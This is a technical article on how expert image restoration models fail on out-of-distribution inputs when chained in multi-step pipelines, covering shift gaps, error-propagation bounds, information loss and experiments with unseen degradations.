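# Out-of-distribution failures of expert image models in multi-step pipelines

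## Expert models, tool chains and distribution shift

An expert image model is a neural network trained to do one narrow job on images, such as removing noise, removing rain or increasing resolution. It often does worse on images unlike its training examples, such as pictures from another camera or with another kind of damage. Engineers call such images out-of-distribution, or OOD. Image-processing software often runs several expert models in a row, each on the output of the one before, so an earlier model's changes may also make an image out-of-distribution for a later one.

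A denoiser followed by a sharpening model is one of the simplest chains. Suppose the denoiser was trained on clean photographs with added Gaussian noise, meaning an independent random number drawn from a bell curve at every pixel, and is then given a JPEG from a phone. *Generating Training Data for Denoising Real RGB Images via Camera Pipeline Simulation* (Jaroensri, Biscarrat and colleagues, 2019) tested this step. The iPhone 8 pictures had an average quality of 32.4 decibels before the Gaussian-trained denoiser ran and 32.3 after (higher is better; the scale is explained below). The same network, trained on a simulation of phone processing, reached 35.2. The Gaussian-trained version left the pictures almost unchanged, noise included, although it cleaned patches with Gaussian noise well.

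Phone noise no longer looks like Gaussian noise by the time it reaches the file. It starts at the sensor as roughly independent errors. The camera then fills in the colours that each sensor pixel didn't record (demosaicking). According to *Deep Universal Blind Image Denoising* (2021), this correlates the noise at neighbouring pixels. The phone's smoothing and JPEG compression change the noise further, leaving a long, smeared grain unlike anything in the denoiser's training data.

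Jaroensri and colleagues didn't attach a sharpening model, but we can work out how sharpening would affect noise. Sharpening exaggerates the differences between neighbouring pixels, including those caused by noise. One standard filter multiplies each pixel by 5 and subtracts its four nearest neighbours. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, this multiplies its variance by 25 + 4 = 29, and its standard deviation by about 5.4. The factor is smaller for phone grain, which is smoother. Camera engineers guard against this amplification. The pipeline in *Modular Neural Image Signal Processing* (2025) sharpens last and uses a mask to confine sharpening mostly to edges, away from noisy flat areas. A sharpening model trained only on clean, slightly blurred pictures wouldn't necessarily avoid amplifying noise.

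The result is a crisp, grainy picture in a valid file, with no error message. Shankar and Parameswaran (2021) warn in *Towards Observability for Production Machine Learning Pipelines* that silent failures like this can occur at any component of a deployed system, where operators often have no correct answers to compare against.

### Restoration as an inverse problem

Researchers usually treat restoration as an inverse problem. Gilton, Ongie and Willett (2020), in *Model Adaptation for Inverse Problems in Imaging*, use the linear form

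y = Ax + ε

where x is the clean image, A the degradation, ε the noise and y the image that the user actually has. In plain denoising A does nothing and only ε matters. In deblurring A averages neighbouring pixels, in super-resolution it throws pixels away, and in accelerated magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) it keeps only some of the frequency measurements that a full scan would record. JPEG compression isn't linear, so there A just stands for whatever procedure does the damage. The task is to get x back from y.

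Often this has no unique answer, because y keeps no trace of whatever A wipes out, so many different clean images fit the same observation. Gilton and colleagues describe the trained network as a mapping from the part of the image that survived to the part that didn't. The network fills in the missing part with what accompanied similar surroundings in the training data. This makes learned restoration work well, but it also makes it narrow. The weights encode assumptions about A, ε and what clean images look like, and a user who has only y may be unable to tell that one of these assumptions is false.

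To learn the mapping, a network needs pairs of damaged images and their clean originals. The easy way to get them is to damage clean images artificially. Jaroensri and colleagues cut about 25,000 patches from a collection of high-quality photographs and generated new degraded versions on every pass through the data. *DiTTo* (2026), a restoration agent, uses a more elaborate recipe. It applies two to six kinds of damage in random order and lowers the maximum severity as the number of kinds increases, from 0.5 for two to 0.2 for six, so that some of the picture survives. It never combines snow with rain streaks or low light. Pairs like these are plentiful and match pixel for pixel, but the recipe is a guess at what real damage looks like, and a bad guess can make the network perform poorly on real images, as happened with the Gaussian denoiser.

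Real pairs require two photographs of the same scene, one damaged and one clean, in exact alignment. This is just about feasible for noise. Plötz and Roth (2017), in *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, shot each scene at high sensitivity (noisy) and again at low sensitivity with an adjusted exposure time (nearly clean), and still had to correct for small movements, exposure errors and changes in the light. Jaroensri and colleagues used sturdy tripods and a shutter cable, and got 20 to 25 test scenes per phone. SIDD, a widely used collection of phone photographs, has about 24,000 pairs according to *Learning Camera-Aware Noise Models* (2020), but they come from five phone models and, according to *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Denoising Learning* (2021), 10 scenes. Rain is harder, because the photographer would need the same street wet and dry in the same light.

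*RealRestorer* (2026) reverses the procedure. It collects damaged photographs from the web, uses strong restoration models to produce the clean versions, and checks a subset by hand. The damage is therefore real, but the clean references may contain the restoration models' own mistakes.

### Measuring the result

Where a clean reference exists, the usual measure is the peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR. Scale the pixel values to run from 0 to 1, take the mean squared error (MSE) between output and reference, and compute

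PSNR = −10·log10(MSE).

An MSE of 0.01 gives a PSNR of 20 dB, and an MSE of 0.0001 gives 40 dB. A difference of 3 dB is about a factor of two in squared error, because 10^0.3 is about 2. So on the iPhone pictures, the network trained on simulated phone processing left roughly half as much squared error as the Gaussian-trained one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 puts a picture at about 20 dB, and the Gaussian-trained denoiser raised such patches to 36.6 dB, cutting the squared error by a factor of about 45. But on the iPhone pictures, its output was practically the same as its input, with a PSNR between the two above 50 dB.

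PSNR can be misleading when the reference image is flawed. *A Preliminary Exploration Towards General Image Restoration* (Kong, Gu et al., 2024) gives an example from a rain dataset whose supposedly clean images contain compression artefacts. A model that removed both the rain and the artefacts produced the cleaner-looking picture but got the lower PSNR.

Three other kinds of measure are common. SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in the output and the reference, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares how the two images activate a network trained for recognition, and lower is better. No-reference scores, such as MUSIQ, CLIP-IQA and MANIQA, are learned estimates of how good an image looks. They are used when there is no clean reference, as is normal once a system is deployed.

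### Where the shift comes from

A distribution shift is a difference in statistics between a model's training data and the data it is used on. It can arise at more than one point in a pipeline.

The degradation can change, so that the data follow y = A₁x + ε′. Gilton and colleagues call this "model drift" and study it with the distribution of clean images held fixed. Even a small change can make a difference. For example, a network that reconstructs MRI scans from a sixth of the measurements may need retraining from scratch to do well with a quarter of them, even though a quarter provides more data. The image content can also change while the degradation stays the same, as when a network trained on knee scans is given brain scans.

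The remaining kind is acquisition shift, a change of sensor, scanner or software. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, give the example of a model trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used on images from conventional 1.5-tesla clinical scanners. *RadEdit* (2023) defines acquisition shift to include changes in the scanner's manufacturer, hardware and software and in the imaging protocol, which affect resolution, contrast, the patient's position and the markings on the image.

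Acquisition shift is named for its cause, not for a term in the equation, and a new device can easily change several terms at once. The phone in the opening case is a new camera, so it also introduces a new kind of noise. In the example from Castro and colleagues, the research scans come mostly from older patients, so the anatomy changes along with the scanner. Outside the laboratory, the three kinds of shift mostly occur together.

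### The shift gap

If a denoiser scores 35 dB on the camera it was trained on and 31 dB on a new one, the 4 dB drop may be due to harder pictures rather than the shift. In *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, a model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is tested on photographs from North America. If the wheat grows more densely there, the heads are harder to pick out, and the score would be lower even for a model trained on North American fields.

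Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022), in *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, separate the two effects with a definition. Let P be the source of the training data and Q the new source. Then

shift gap = (score on Q when trained on Q) − (score on Q when trained on P).

Both terms use the same test images, so the difficulty of those images cancels out. The table gives their SSIM scores for a U-Net, a standard convolutional network, on MRI reconstruction. The second column roughly sorts their cases into the kinds of shift above.

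| Change from P to Q | Mainly a shift in | Trained on Q | Trained on P | Shift gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knees to brains | content | 0.9187 | 0.8521 | 0.0666 |
| New York knee scans to Stanford knee scans | acquisition | 0.7164 | 0.6830 | 0.0334 |
| One MRI contrast setting to another | acquisition | 0.9026 | 0.8506 | 0.0520 |
| 4× to 2× acceleration | degradation | 0.9004 | 0.8385 | 0.0619 |
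| Whole collection to its hardest scans | difficulty only | 0.6865 | 0.6861 | 0.0004 |

The network scores only 0.686 in the last row, but a network trained on those very scans does no better. The low score reflects the finer detail in the scans, so adapting the network to the new source will not help. In the 2× row, the mismatch between training and test data does lower performance. A scan at 2× acceleration keeps about twice as many measurements as one at 4×, which makes the problem easier, but a network trained at 4× still does much worse on it than one trained at 2×.

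Raw scores can also completely hide a failure to generalize. The Gaussian-trained denoiser of Jaroensri and colleagues scored 41.0 dB on Samsung Galaxy S7 pictures, well above its 36.6 dB on the Gaussian noise it was built for. But the S7 pictures scored 41.1 dB before denoising, so the denoiser made them slightly worse by this measure. The network trained on simulated phone processing raised them to 42.5 dB.

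A fair comparison is hard to make because it needs a training set from the new source about as large as the original one, and people who had that would often just use it. *WILDS* did not have enough data for the full comparison on any of its ten datasets. On some it trained on a mixture of old and new data instead, and on others it used comparisons that do not control for difficulty. A published drop in score therefore often mixes the effects of shift and difficulty, so it is worth checking which comparison produced it. The iPhone result controls for difficulty reasonably well, because the two networks were tested on the same pictures and scored 32.3 and 35.2 dB, a gap of 2.9 dB. The better network was trained on simulated rather than real phone pictures, so the true gap could be larger.

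### Fixed chains, planned chains and agents

The effect of a distribution shift on the final image also depends on how the software combines its tools. A fixed chain applies the same tools in the same order to every input, with no checks between steps. Phones process images in roughly this way, through demosaicking, denoising, tone adjustment, sharpening and compression. If the denoiser leaves grain in the image, the sharpening step always receives it.

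Other systems plan the chain for each image. A controlling model identifies what is wrong with the picture, then selects the tools and their order. *An Intelligent Agentic System for Complex Image Restoration Problems* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) mentions an earlier system in which a vision-language model (one that takes in images and answers in text) writes such a plan directly. A planner might well select a denoiser that suits phone photos. But the software may then run the whole plan without examining the middle states, the partly processed images that pass from one tool to the next.

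Zhu and colleagues built an agent, AgenticIR, that checks the image after each attempted repair. Its toolbox holds three to six existing models for each of eight degradations. The agent inspects the image, plans a sequence of operations, and tries tools for the first one, checking after each attempt whether that degradation has gone. If the operation fails, the agent returns to the earlier image and makes a new plan, so it is effectively searching a tree of possible sequences. For these checks, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a vision-language model to grade the severity of each degradation, because a single overall quality score doesn't show whether a particular one, such as noise, has gone.

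In the opening case, an agent like this might notice that the grain is still there after denoising and try another tool. But the inspecting model could miss the grain, because its own training data may also lack phone grain.

The evidence comes from several kinds of work. Mathematical analysis can bound how far an error may grow along a chain, under assumptions that real networks may not meet. Experiments in which researchers add the damage themselves can identify a cause, but only for artificial damage. Tests on real cameras, scanners and microscopes cover damage that occurs in practice, though they usually can't show which of several changes was responsible. Experiments on whole chains can show whether later tools repair an early mistake or make it worse. Studies of recognition and diagnosis on restored images can show whether a difference of a few decibels matters for those tasks. Agent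 benchmarks measure how much an agent gains from choosing tools, checking results and undoing steps, and fault-injection tests, in which researchers deliberately break a tool, measure how often the controlling model detects the fault. Trials of shift detection and of test-time adaptation (adjusting a model on the image it has just received) can show that a remedy works for the shifts the researchers tried, which may not be the ones a user meets.

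## What theory says about mismatch and error propagation

A restoration network is usually trained to minimise the average squared error ‖f(y) − x‖², where y is a damaged image, x its clean original and f(y) the network's output. The best output for a given y is the conditional mean E[x | y], the average of all the clean images that could have produced y, weighted by their probability given y. Suppose a pixel is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1) in the clean image. An output of 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 either way, while an output of 0 or 1 has an expected squared error of 0.5. The best output is therefore a grey that occurs in none of the possible clean images, which is why networks trained on squared error tend to blur.

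Bayes' rule shows where the weighting comes from:

p(x | y) ∝ p(y | x) · p(x)

The factor p(y | x) describes the damage, and p(x) describes how common each clean image is. The network learns both from its training set. *Analysis of Mismatched Estimation Errors Using Gradients of Partition Functions* (2013) defines a mismatched estimator as the conditional mean under an incorrect joint distribution of x and y. An expert model applied to the wrong kind of image is roughly a mismatched estimator.

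A real network only approximates the conditional mean. *Enhanced Denoising and Convergent Regularisation Using Tweedie Scaling* (2025) shows that tuning a single extra parameter can bring an imperfectly trained denoiser closer to the optimum. Far from the training data, the output may not be a conditional mean under any sensible assumptions. The theory of mismatched estimators covers the failures where the output is still close to such a mean.

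### A denoiser for a single number

The simplest denoiser handles one number. Let the clean signal x have mean 0 and variance 1, and let y = x + n, where the noise n is independent of x and has mean 0 and variance s. A linear denoiser multiplies y by a factor a. Its expected squared error is

(1 − a)² + a²s

where (1 − a)² comes from signal that the denoiser removes and a²s from noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative to zero gives a = 1/(1 + s), with an error of s/(1 + s). If x and n are Gaussian, this is also the conditional mean, so no nonlinear network could do better.

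When trained at s = 1, this denoiser learns to halve its input. On data with the same noise, this reduces the error from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. On almost clean data, with s = 0.01, the denoiser still halves its input, which raises the error from 0.01 to 0.25 + 0.0025 = 0.2525. The squared error is then 25 times larger, a loss of 14 dB, almost all of it from removed signal. A second pass brings the total factor to 0.25 and the error to about 0.563.

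In the opposite mismatch, a denoiser trained at s = 0.1 learns a factor of 0.909. When applied at s = 1, it lets most of the noise through, and its error is about 0.835, compared with an attainable error of 0.5.

| Trained at | Used at | Total factor | Error | Error if left alone | Lowest attainable error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s = 1 | s = 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s = 1 | s = 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.2525 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
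| s = 1, applied twice | s = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.563 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| s = 1, applied twice | s = 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.5 |
| s = 0.1 | s = 1 | 0.909 | 0.835 | 1 | 0.5 |

In this model, a denoiser that is too weak for the noise still improves on the raw data. A denoiser that is too strong can do harm, and the one trained at s = 1 does so whenever the true noise variance is below 1/3. (Experiments on real restoration chains, which come later, measure this kind of damage to clean images.)

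In the fourth row, the data have exactly the noise that the denoiser was trained on, but two passes are still worse than one. The output of the first pass has a variance of only 0.5, compared with 2 for the training inputs, and is best left unchanged. It is out-of-distribution only because the denoiser has already processed it.

If a* is the right factor, mismatch adds (a − a*)²(1 + s) to the error, which is the average squared difference between the outputs of the mismatched and correct denoisers. More general results relate the extra error to relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when they agree. *Mismatched Estimation in Large Linear Systems* (2015) cites such a result by Verdú for a wrong p(x) under Gaussian noise. *Information, Estimation, and Prediction for Discrete Memoryless Channels via Poissonization* (2026) covers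 discrete data and allows both p(x) and p(y | x) to be wrong, so it covers wrong assumptions about the damage as well as the images. These results explain the extra error after the fact, but an engineer can't use them to predict it without knowing the true distribution.

### How much mismatch matters

Because the penalty is quadratic, small mismatches add little error, so an OOD input needn't cause a visible failure. If the assumed noise variance is half or double the true one, the single-number denoiser's error is at most one eighth above the optimum, or about 0.5 dB. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a similar result for a much more complicated denoiser on images of handwritten digits, where an error of 3 dB (a factor of two) in the assumed signal-to-noise ratio had a negligible effect.

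Real denoisers also respond differently to overestimated and underestimated noise. *Optimal Combination of Image Denoisers* (2017) tested networks trained at noise standard deviations of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on noise levels in between. The best network was always the one trained just above the actual level. At a level of 15, for example, the network trained at 20 beat the one trained at 10. In this example, the single-number model gives the same ranking if the signal's standard deviation is below about 25 on the same scale, and the reverse ranking if the signal is stronger. The networks trained just above the actual level may do better because the fine detail that a denoiser has trouble separating from noise is mostly weak.

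One response to mismatch is to train a single denoiser on many noise levels. According to *One Size Fits All* (2020), such a denoiser may not do equally well at all of them, and is usually weakest at low noise. The single-number model suggests why. Suppose half the training data have s = 1 and half have s = 0.01, and the denoiser must use one factor for both. The best compromise is a = 1/(1 + 0.505), or about 0.664. The error at s = 1 is then 0.554, only 11% above the optimum, but at s = 0.01 it is 0.117, about 12 times the optimum. Noisy images contribute most of the average squared error in training, so the compromise is closer to the best factor for them. An image network can do better than this by estimating the noise from flat areas, but its training error is still weighted towards noisy images.

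The textbook rule that training conditions should match test conditions assumes unlimited data. According to *Precise Performance of Linear Denoisers in the Proportional Regime* (2026), when the number of training examples is only a modest multiple of the number of values in each example, the best noise level for training a linear denoiser generally differs from the level in use.

Someone with many observations could also estimate s from them and reset the factor. If the signal's variance is still 1, the average of y² is 1 + s, so an average of 1.01 would indicate low noise. Test-time adaptation, whose trials are covered later, relies on similar evidence.

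### The propagation bound

Errors can be tracked along a pipeline by comparing its trained networks f₁, f₂, … with the ideal stages g₁, g₂, … that they approximate. Both chains start from the same image, and e_k is the distance between their outputs after stage k. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on e_k from two constants for each stage. The stage's own error ε_k limits how far f_k and g_k can differ on the same input. The Lipschitz constant L_k limits how much g_k can magnify a difference between inputs, so if two inputs are a distance D apart, its outputs are at most L_k·D apart.

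At stage k, the real network receives the real middle state, which is already off by e_{k−1}. Imagine feeding that same middle state to the ideal stage. The two outputs differ by at most ε_k. The ideal stage's output on this flawed input differs from its output on the ideal input by at most L_k·e_{k−1}. Adding the two gives

e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k · e_{k−1}

with e₀ = 0. After three stages this becomes

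e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁

so every later stage can magnify an early error. These are distances, comparable to the square roots of the squared errors above.

Take three stages that each magnify by up to 1.5. The last column below is the bound on the final result.

| Own errors ε₁, ε₂, ε₃ | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
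| 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.1375 |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.1975 |

In the second row, a new camera increases only the first tool's error. That increase of 0.04 adds 0.09 to the final bound. In the third row, the altered middle state also increases the second tool's error, ε₂, which adds another 0.06. The recursion accounts for the growth from 0.04 to 0.09, but it can't predict the increase in ε₂, which has to be measured on the middle states the pipeline actually produces.

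If every L were 0.5 instead, the weights on the three errors would be 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The bound would start at 0.0175, and a first error of 0.05 would raise it only to 0.0275. Whether a chain amplifies or reduces early errors depends on its stages. Rocha and colleagues point out that an exact stage has ε = 0. A lossless format conversion, for instance, adds no error of its own. An exact stage can still magnify an error it receives.

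### Where the bound stops helping

The derivation needs ε_k to hold for every input that stage k can receive. A test score doesn't establish this because it measures the average error on test images, which usually resemble the training images. After a shift, the stage receives images that differ from both.

In the single-number denoiser example, the error can grow without limit. On clean data the ideal stage returns its input unchanged, while the trained one halves it. An input of 1 therefore gives an error of 0.5, an input of 3 gives an error of 1.5, and no finite ε covers all inputs. Pixel values have a limited range, so a finite ε always exists for images, but it may be so large that the bound permits almost any output. A real network's error also need not level off away from its training data. Rocha and colleagues note that a network with piecewise-linear activations continues the linear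 function of its outermost region, however far the input goes.

One can split the error differently and ask for ε_k only on the ideal inputs. L_k must then describe the trained network itself, and that number can be large. Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, prove that it has to be large for a certain kind of restorer. They consider deterministic networks, which always give the same output for the same input, and degradations that destroy some information. If the network's outputs look like natural images and also fit the damaged inputs, then its Lipschitz constant is at least

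m₁/√W − m₂

where m₁ and m₂ are constants and W measures how far the pairs of outputs and inputs are from real pairs of clean and damaged images. As W approaches zero, the network must become infinitely sensitive.

The reason is easier to see in the single-number case at s = 1, which Ohayon and colleagues also use. For each y, the possible clean values spread around 0.5y with a variance of 0.5. The conditional mean, 0.5y, does not reproduce this spread and has a Lipschitz constant of just 0.5. A network that must reproduce the spread with only one output per input has to swing rapidly up and down as y changes, so nearby inputs get very different outputs. When Ohayon and colleagues penalized changes in the output under small disturbances of y, the network's outputs swung less but matched the real distribution less well.

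So restorers built to give crisp, natural-looking results may be fragile in the middle of a chain. The experiments in the same work only partly support this. Among well-known super-resolution models, those with lower W were less robust on average to adversarial attacks, which are small changes designed to do as much damage as possible. A preceding denoiser's errors aren't designed to do damage, so they may miss the directions to which the restorer is sensitive.

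That is also why real chains may do much better than the bound, which assumes that every discrepancy is in the direction the next stage magnifies most and that all the errors add up. If the errors in the first row of the table were independent and each stage magnified them by the full 1.5, their typical combined size would be about 0.029 rather than 0.0475. Similarly, the sharpening filter described earlier magnifies a fine checkerboard pattern 9 times, so L = 9, but it magnifies independent noise only about 5.4 times and does not magnify a uniform change in brightness. A bound with L = 9 is correct for all three errors but tight only for the checkerboard.

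Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Can a Leaderboard Certify?*, test a closely related bound, for software agents that write literature reviews rather than for image pipelines. They require the error limits to hold only on the states that their benchmark reaches, and add a slack term for sudden jumps such as a cut-off. This makes the constants measurable, but the guarantee then covers only those states. Because the intermediate results of published systems can't be set from outside, they tested the bound on synthetic four-stage chains, and it held on 95 to 100% of them. The observed discrepancy was 0.79 of the bound after the first stage but only 0.21 after the fourth. By the fourth stage the bound was above 1, the largest discrepancy possible, so it no longer ruled anything out.

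Han and colleagues also estimated magnification, and got 0.89 across four published review-writing systems and 1.74 for the writing stage of an in-house agent. The lower figure is weak evidence that differences don't grow, because the inputs in those runs were already 0.74 to 1.00 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, which left little room for growth. For image chains, L would have to be measured on the tools in question, using the small differences that an upstream tool actually produces.

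### Information that a later tool cannot recover

The bound treats all errors alike, but some are reversible. In the single-number example, halving loses no information, so a later stage could double the value and bring the error back from 0.2525 to 0.01. Saving the result as an ordinary 8-bit image would make some of the error permanent. Two passes compress the contrast to a quarter, so 256 brightness levels are reduced to about 64, and no later tool can recover which of four original levels a pixel had.

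In *Position*, Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026) call such a step an irreversible projection and give masking, coarse rounding and aggressive denoising as examples. If two scans differ only in a faint spot and a denoiser smooths the spot away, the denoised scans are identical, so any later model must give the same answer for both. If the two cases are equally common, a diagnosis from the denoised scan is wrong half the time, however good the diagnostic model is. A later restoration model could add a spot, but it would have to add it to both scans or to neither.

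The general rule is the data processing inequality. Let q be the thing of interest, such as the diagnosis, y the image, and z the result of processing y without any other information about q. Then

I(q; z) ≤ I(q; y)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about the other. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching statement about errors for two classes: the best possible classifier does at least as well on the original data as on any processed version.

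Preprocessing can help practical classifiers a lot, because they fall short of the best possible classifier. Turgeman and Tirer study a classifier that estimates the average of each class from labelled examples and assigns each new case to the class with the nearer average. With 1,000 measurements per case, ten examples per class and moderately separated classes (a signal-to-noise ratio of 4), their formula gives an error rate of about 30%. Reducing the data to 100 dimensions without weakening the difference between the classes lowers the error rate to about 10%. A classifier using the true averages would have an error rate of 2.3% in both cases. The reduction helps because it removes variation that ten examples are too few to average out, even though it adds no information about the class.

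So the inequality doesn't show that restoring an image before recognition is pointless. Turgeman and Tirer add that processing should obviously help when it narrows the gap between new data and the data an already trained classifier was trained on. The inequality does mean that better downstream tools can't fix the scan example if they see only the processed image. Keeping the original removes that restriction, which is one advantage of an agent such as AgenticIR that can return to an earlier image when a repair fails.

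Distribution shift makes it harder to predict what information processing will remove. Zhan and colleagues observe that the same processing steps can erase different distinctions under new conditions. For example, a smoothing strength that preserved all the relevant detail on one scanner may remove some of it on another scanner with finer detail or a different noise level.

### The argument for certifying pipelines

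Zhan and colleagues conclude that people who publish a processing pipeline should state the conditions under which it has been shown to work. They write about scientific data such as brain recordings, which pass through many processing steps before anyone trains a model on them. A laboratory may document every step without testing which changes in sensor, site or noise make the pipeline fail. If a model then fails on new data, nobody can tell whether the model, the pipeline or the combination of the two is at fault. They propose giving each pipeline a machine-readable description of its permitted settings, assumptions and known failure modes, and testing it within a declared computing budget.

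This would pair each ε_k in the bound with the range of inputs on which someone had measured it. The Gaussian-trained denoiser would come with a note that its developers had tested it only on independent Gaussian noise, so an engineer could see that a compressed phone picture was outside that range.

Their own evidence is weaker than its headline number suggests. They combined 864 ways of preprocessing electroencephalography (EEG) recordings with 284 ways of measuring how strongly the signals from two electrodes are related. They tested each combination in two datasets, of 64 and 53 people, for a difference in left-right asymmetry between people with depression and healthy controls. Out of 245,376 combinations, only one gave a significant result in both datasets with a stable direction and ordering. But they also cite earlier analyses that found a related asymmetry, long proposed as a marker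 of depression, to be weak or unreliable. If there is little real difference to find, almost no combination should pass, however sound the preprocessing. The audit shows that a significant result in one dataset is a poor guide to the result in the other, but it can't show how often preprocessing is the cause.

The strongest objection for image chains is the amount of testing required. AgenticIR's toolbox has at least three models for each of eight degradations. Choosing three different degradations in order and one of three models for each gives 336 × 27 = 9,072 three-step chains, even without varying the camera or the severity of the damage. Zhan and colleagues reply that a laboratory can test a limited selection, publish what it covered, and let others reuse the records.

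Using the recursion, engineers could measure ε and L for each tool, so the work would grow with the number of tools rather than the number of chains. But the tests for each tool would have to include outputs from the tools that may run before it, which brings back some of the combinatorial growth. The range a tool has been tested on is also hard to specify, because one number can describe a noise level but not a picture's history of demosaicking, smoothing and compression.

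## Controlled experiments with degradations absent from training

Researchers can avoid the problem of describing an image's history by degrading the image themselves. They train a network on one degradation setting, then test it on that setting and on a changed one. These experiments often omit a second model trained on the new setting, which is needed to measure the shift gap.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Likelihood Network for Image Restoration with Multiple Degradation Levels*, trained a network to fill a blank 32×32 square in the middle of 64×64 pictures of faces, and it scored 24.45 dB. When they shrank the square to 20×20, which should be easier, the score fell to 15.62 dB. A network trained on the smaller square scored 32.27 dB on it, so the shift gap between the two networks was 16.65 dB, a factor of about 46 in squared error. The second network generalized just as poorly,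 and its score dropped to 15.67 dB when the square moved by up to 10 pixels.

The likely reason is that the central pixels were always blank in training, so the networks never learned how to respond to real content there. A smaller or displaced square leaves real content in some of those pixels.

Guo and colleagues also varied the share of missing pixels and, for super-resolution, the blur applied before shrinking the image. The table gives scores in dB.

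| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Score | Comparison model | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fill a square | 32×32, centred | 20×20, centred | 15.62 | 32.27 | 16.65 |
| Fill a square | 20×20, centred | 20×20, displaced | 15.67 | 30.87 | 15.20 |
| Fill in scattered pixels | 75% missing | 15% missing | 24.64 | 34.36 | 9.72 |
| Double the resolution | no blur | blur of width 2.6 | 26.39 | 34.97 | 8.58 |

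Only the first row is a shift gap in the strict sense. In the other rows, the comparison model had trained on a range of settings that included the test condition. The comparison model in the last row, DL-Net, was also given the blur, which may account for some of the 8.58 dB. DL-Net applies the known blur and shrinking to the network's output, compares the result with the actual input, and adjusts the network's last hidden features to reduce the mismatch. Still, the ordinary super-resolution network lost most of its advantage over bicubic interpolation, which fell from almost 4 dB without blur to less than 0.3 dB at a blur width of 2.6.

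### Recent tests at unseen noise levels and on unseen damage

Large shift gaps also occur in current models. *Learning to Restore More* (Gao, Ma and Chen, 2026) tested models trained on noise with standard deviations of 15, 25 and 50 (on the 0–255 pixel scale) at levels of 60 and 100. It didn't include a model trained at those higher levels, but we can estimate what one would have scored. The table shows scores for one of the tested models, Perceive-IR, on a standard set of 68 photographs. The first three restored scores come from a comparison in *Bend the Basics* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026). We calculated the scores of the noisy images from the noise level, assuming no clipping.

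| Noise level | In training? | Noisy image (dB) | Restored (dB) | Gain (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | yes | 24.6 | 34.13 | 9.5 |
| 25 | yes | 20.2 | 31.53 | 11.4 |
| 50 | yes | 14.2 | 28.31 | 14.2 |
| 60 | no | 12.6 | 27.13 | 14.6 |
| 100 | no | 8.1 | 20.65 | 12.5 |

Doubling the noise from 25 to 50 lowers the score by 3.2 dB. If doubling it again lowered the score by about the same amount, a model trained at 100 would score about 25.1 dB, which puts the shift gap at roughly 4.4 dB. The same extrapolation gives a gap of only about 0.3 dB at 60. So the model works well just outside its training range and badly at twice the maximum, though even there its output is much better than the noisy image. This was also true of the single-number denoiser when it was too weak for the noise.

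Gao and colleagues compare four models and emphasize that their extended version of Perceive-IR does best in three of four tests, but it beats the original by between 0.01 and 0.14 dB. At a level of 100, all four models score between 20.59 and 20.74 dB on these photographs, so each has nearly all of the estimated gap.

He and colleagues changed the type of damage instead. They trained their model, FIT, and the simpler model it builds on, JIT, on haze, rain, Gaussian noise, motion blur and low light. They then tested both on three kinds of damage that were absent from training:

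| Unseen damage | JIT (dB) | FIT (dB) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 27.63 | 28.11 |
| Real sensor noise | 29.21 | 29.78 |
| Defocus blur | 23.41 | 23.94 |

FIT scores about half a decibel higher each time, which He and colleagues take as a sign that it has learned something transferable about damage. They may be right, but the table has no scores for the unrestored images or for a model trained on these kinds of damage. Heavily compressed photographs can score in the high 20s without any restoration, so 28.11 dB could mean a useful repair or almost none. The experiment can rank the two models but doesn't measure the shift gap.

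### How super-resolution networks separate degradations

Networks often respond to unfamiliar damage by leaving it in place, as the Gaussian-trained denoiser did with the iPhone pictures. In *Discovering Distinctive "Semantics" in Super-Resolution Networks*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause in the networks' internal features. They started with CinCGAN, a super-resolution network designed for images with unknown damage. It cleaned images with the mixture of noise, blur and pixel shifts found in its training data, but returned images with other noise, or with the wear of old film, almost unchanged. BM3D, an older denoising algorithm, smoothed all of them to a similar degree, though it blurred the textures.

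To find out whether CinCGAN distinguished between these kinds of damage, Liu and colleagues ran it on 100 images of each kind and recorded a deep layer's features for each image. They reduced each image's features to 50 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then plotted the images as points on a plane with t-SNE, which is designed to keep images with similar features close together. They also computed the Calinski–Harabasz index of the points, which is high when groups are compact and far apart.

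The points clustered by type of damage, even when the images showed the same scenes. CinCGAN had been trained on damaged images, so the team repeated the test with SRGAN, which had seen only clean images shrunk by bicubic downsampling. They gave it clean, blurred and noisy versions of the same scenes and again got three clusters. An image classifier's features instead grouped pictures by the object they showed, even after the researchers added blur and noise. Liu and colleagues use "semantics" to mean what a network's features represent, which is the picture's content for a classifier and the type of damage for a super-resolution network.

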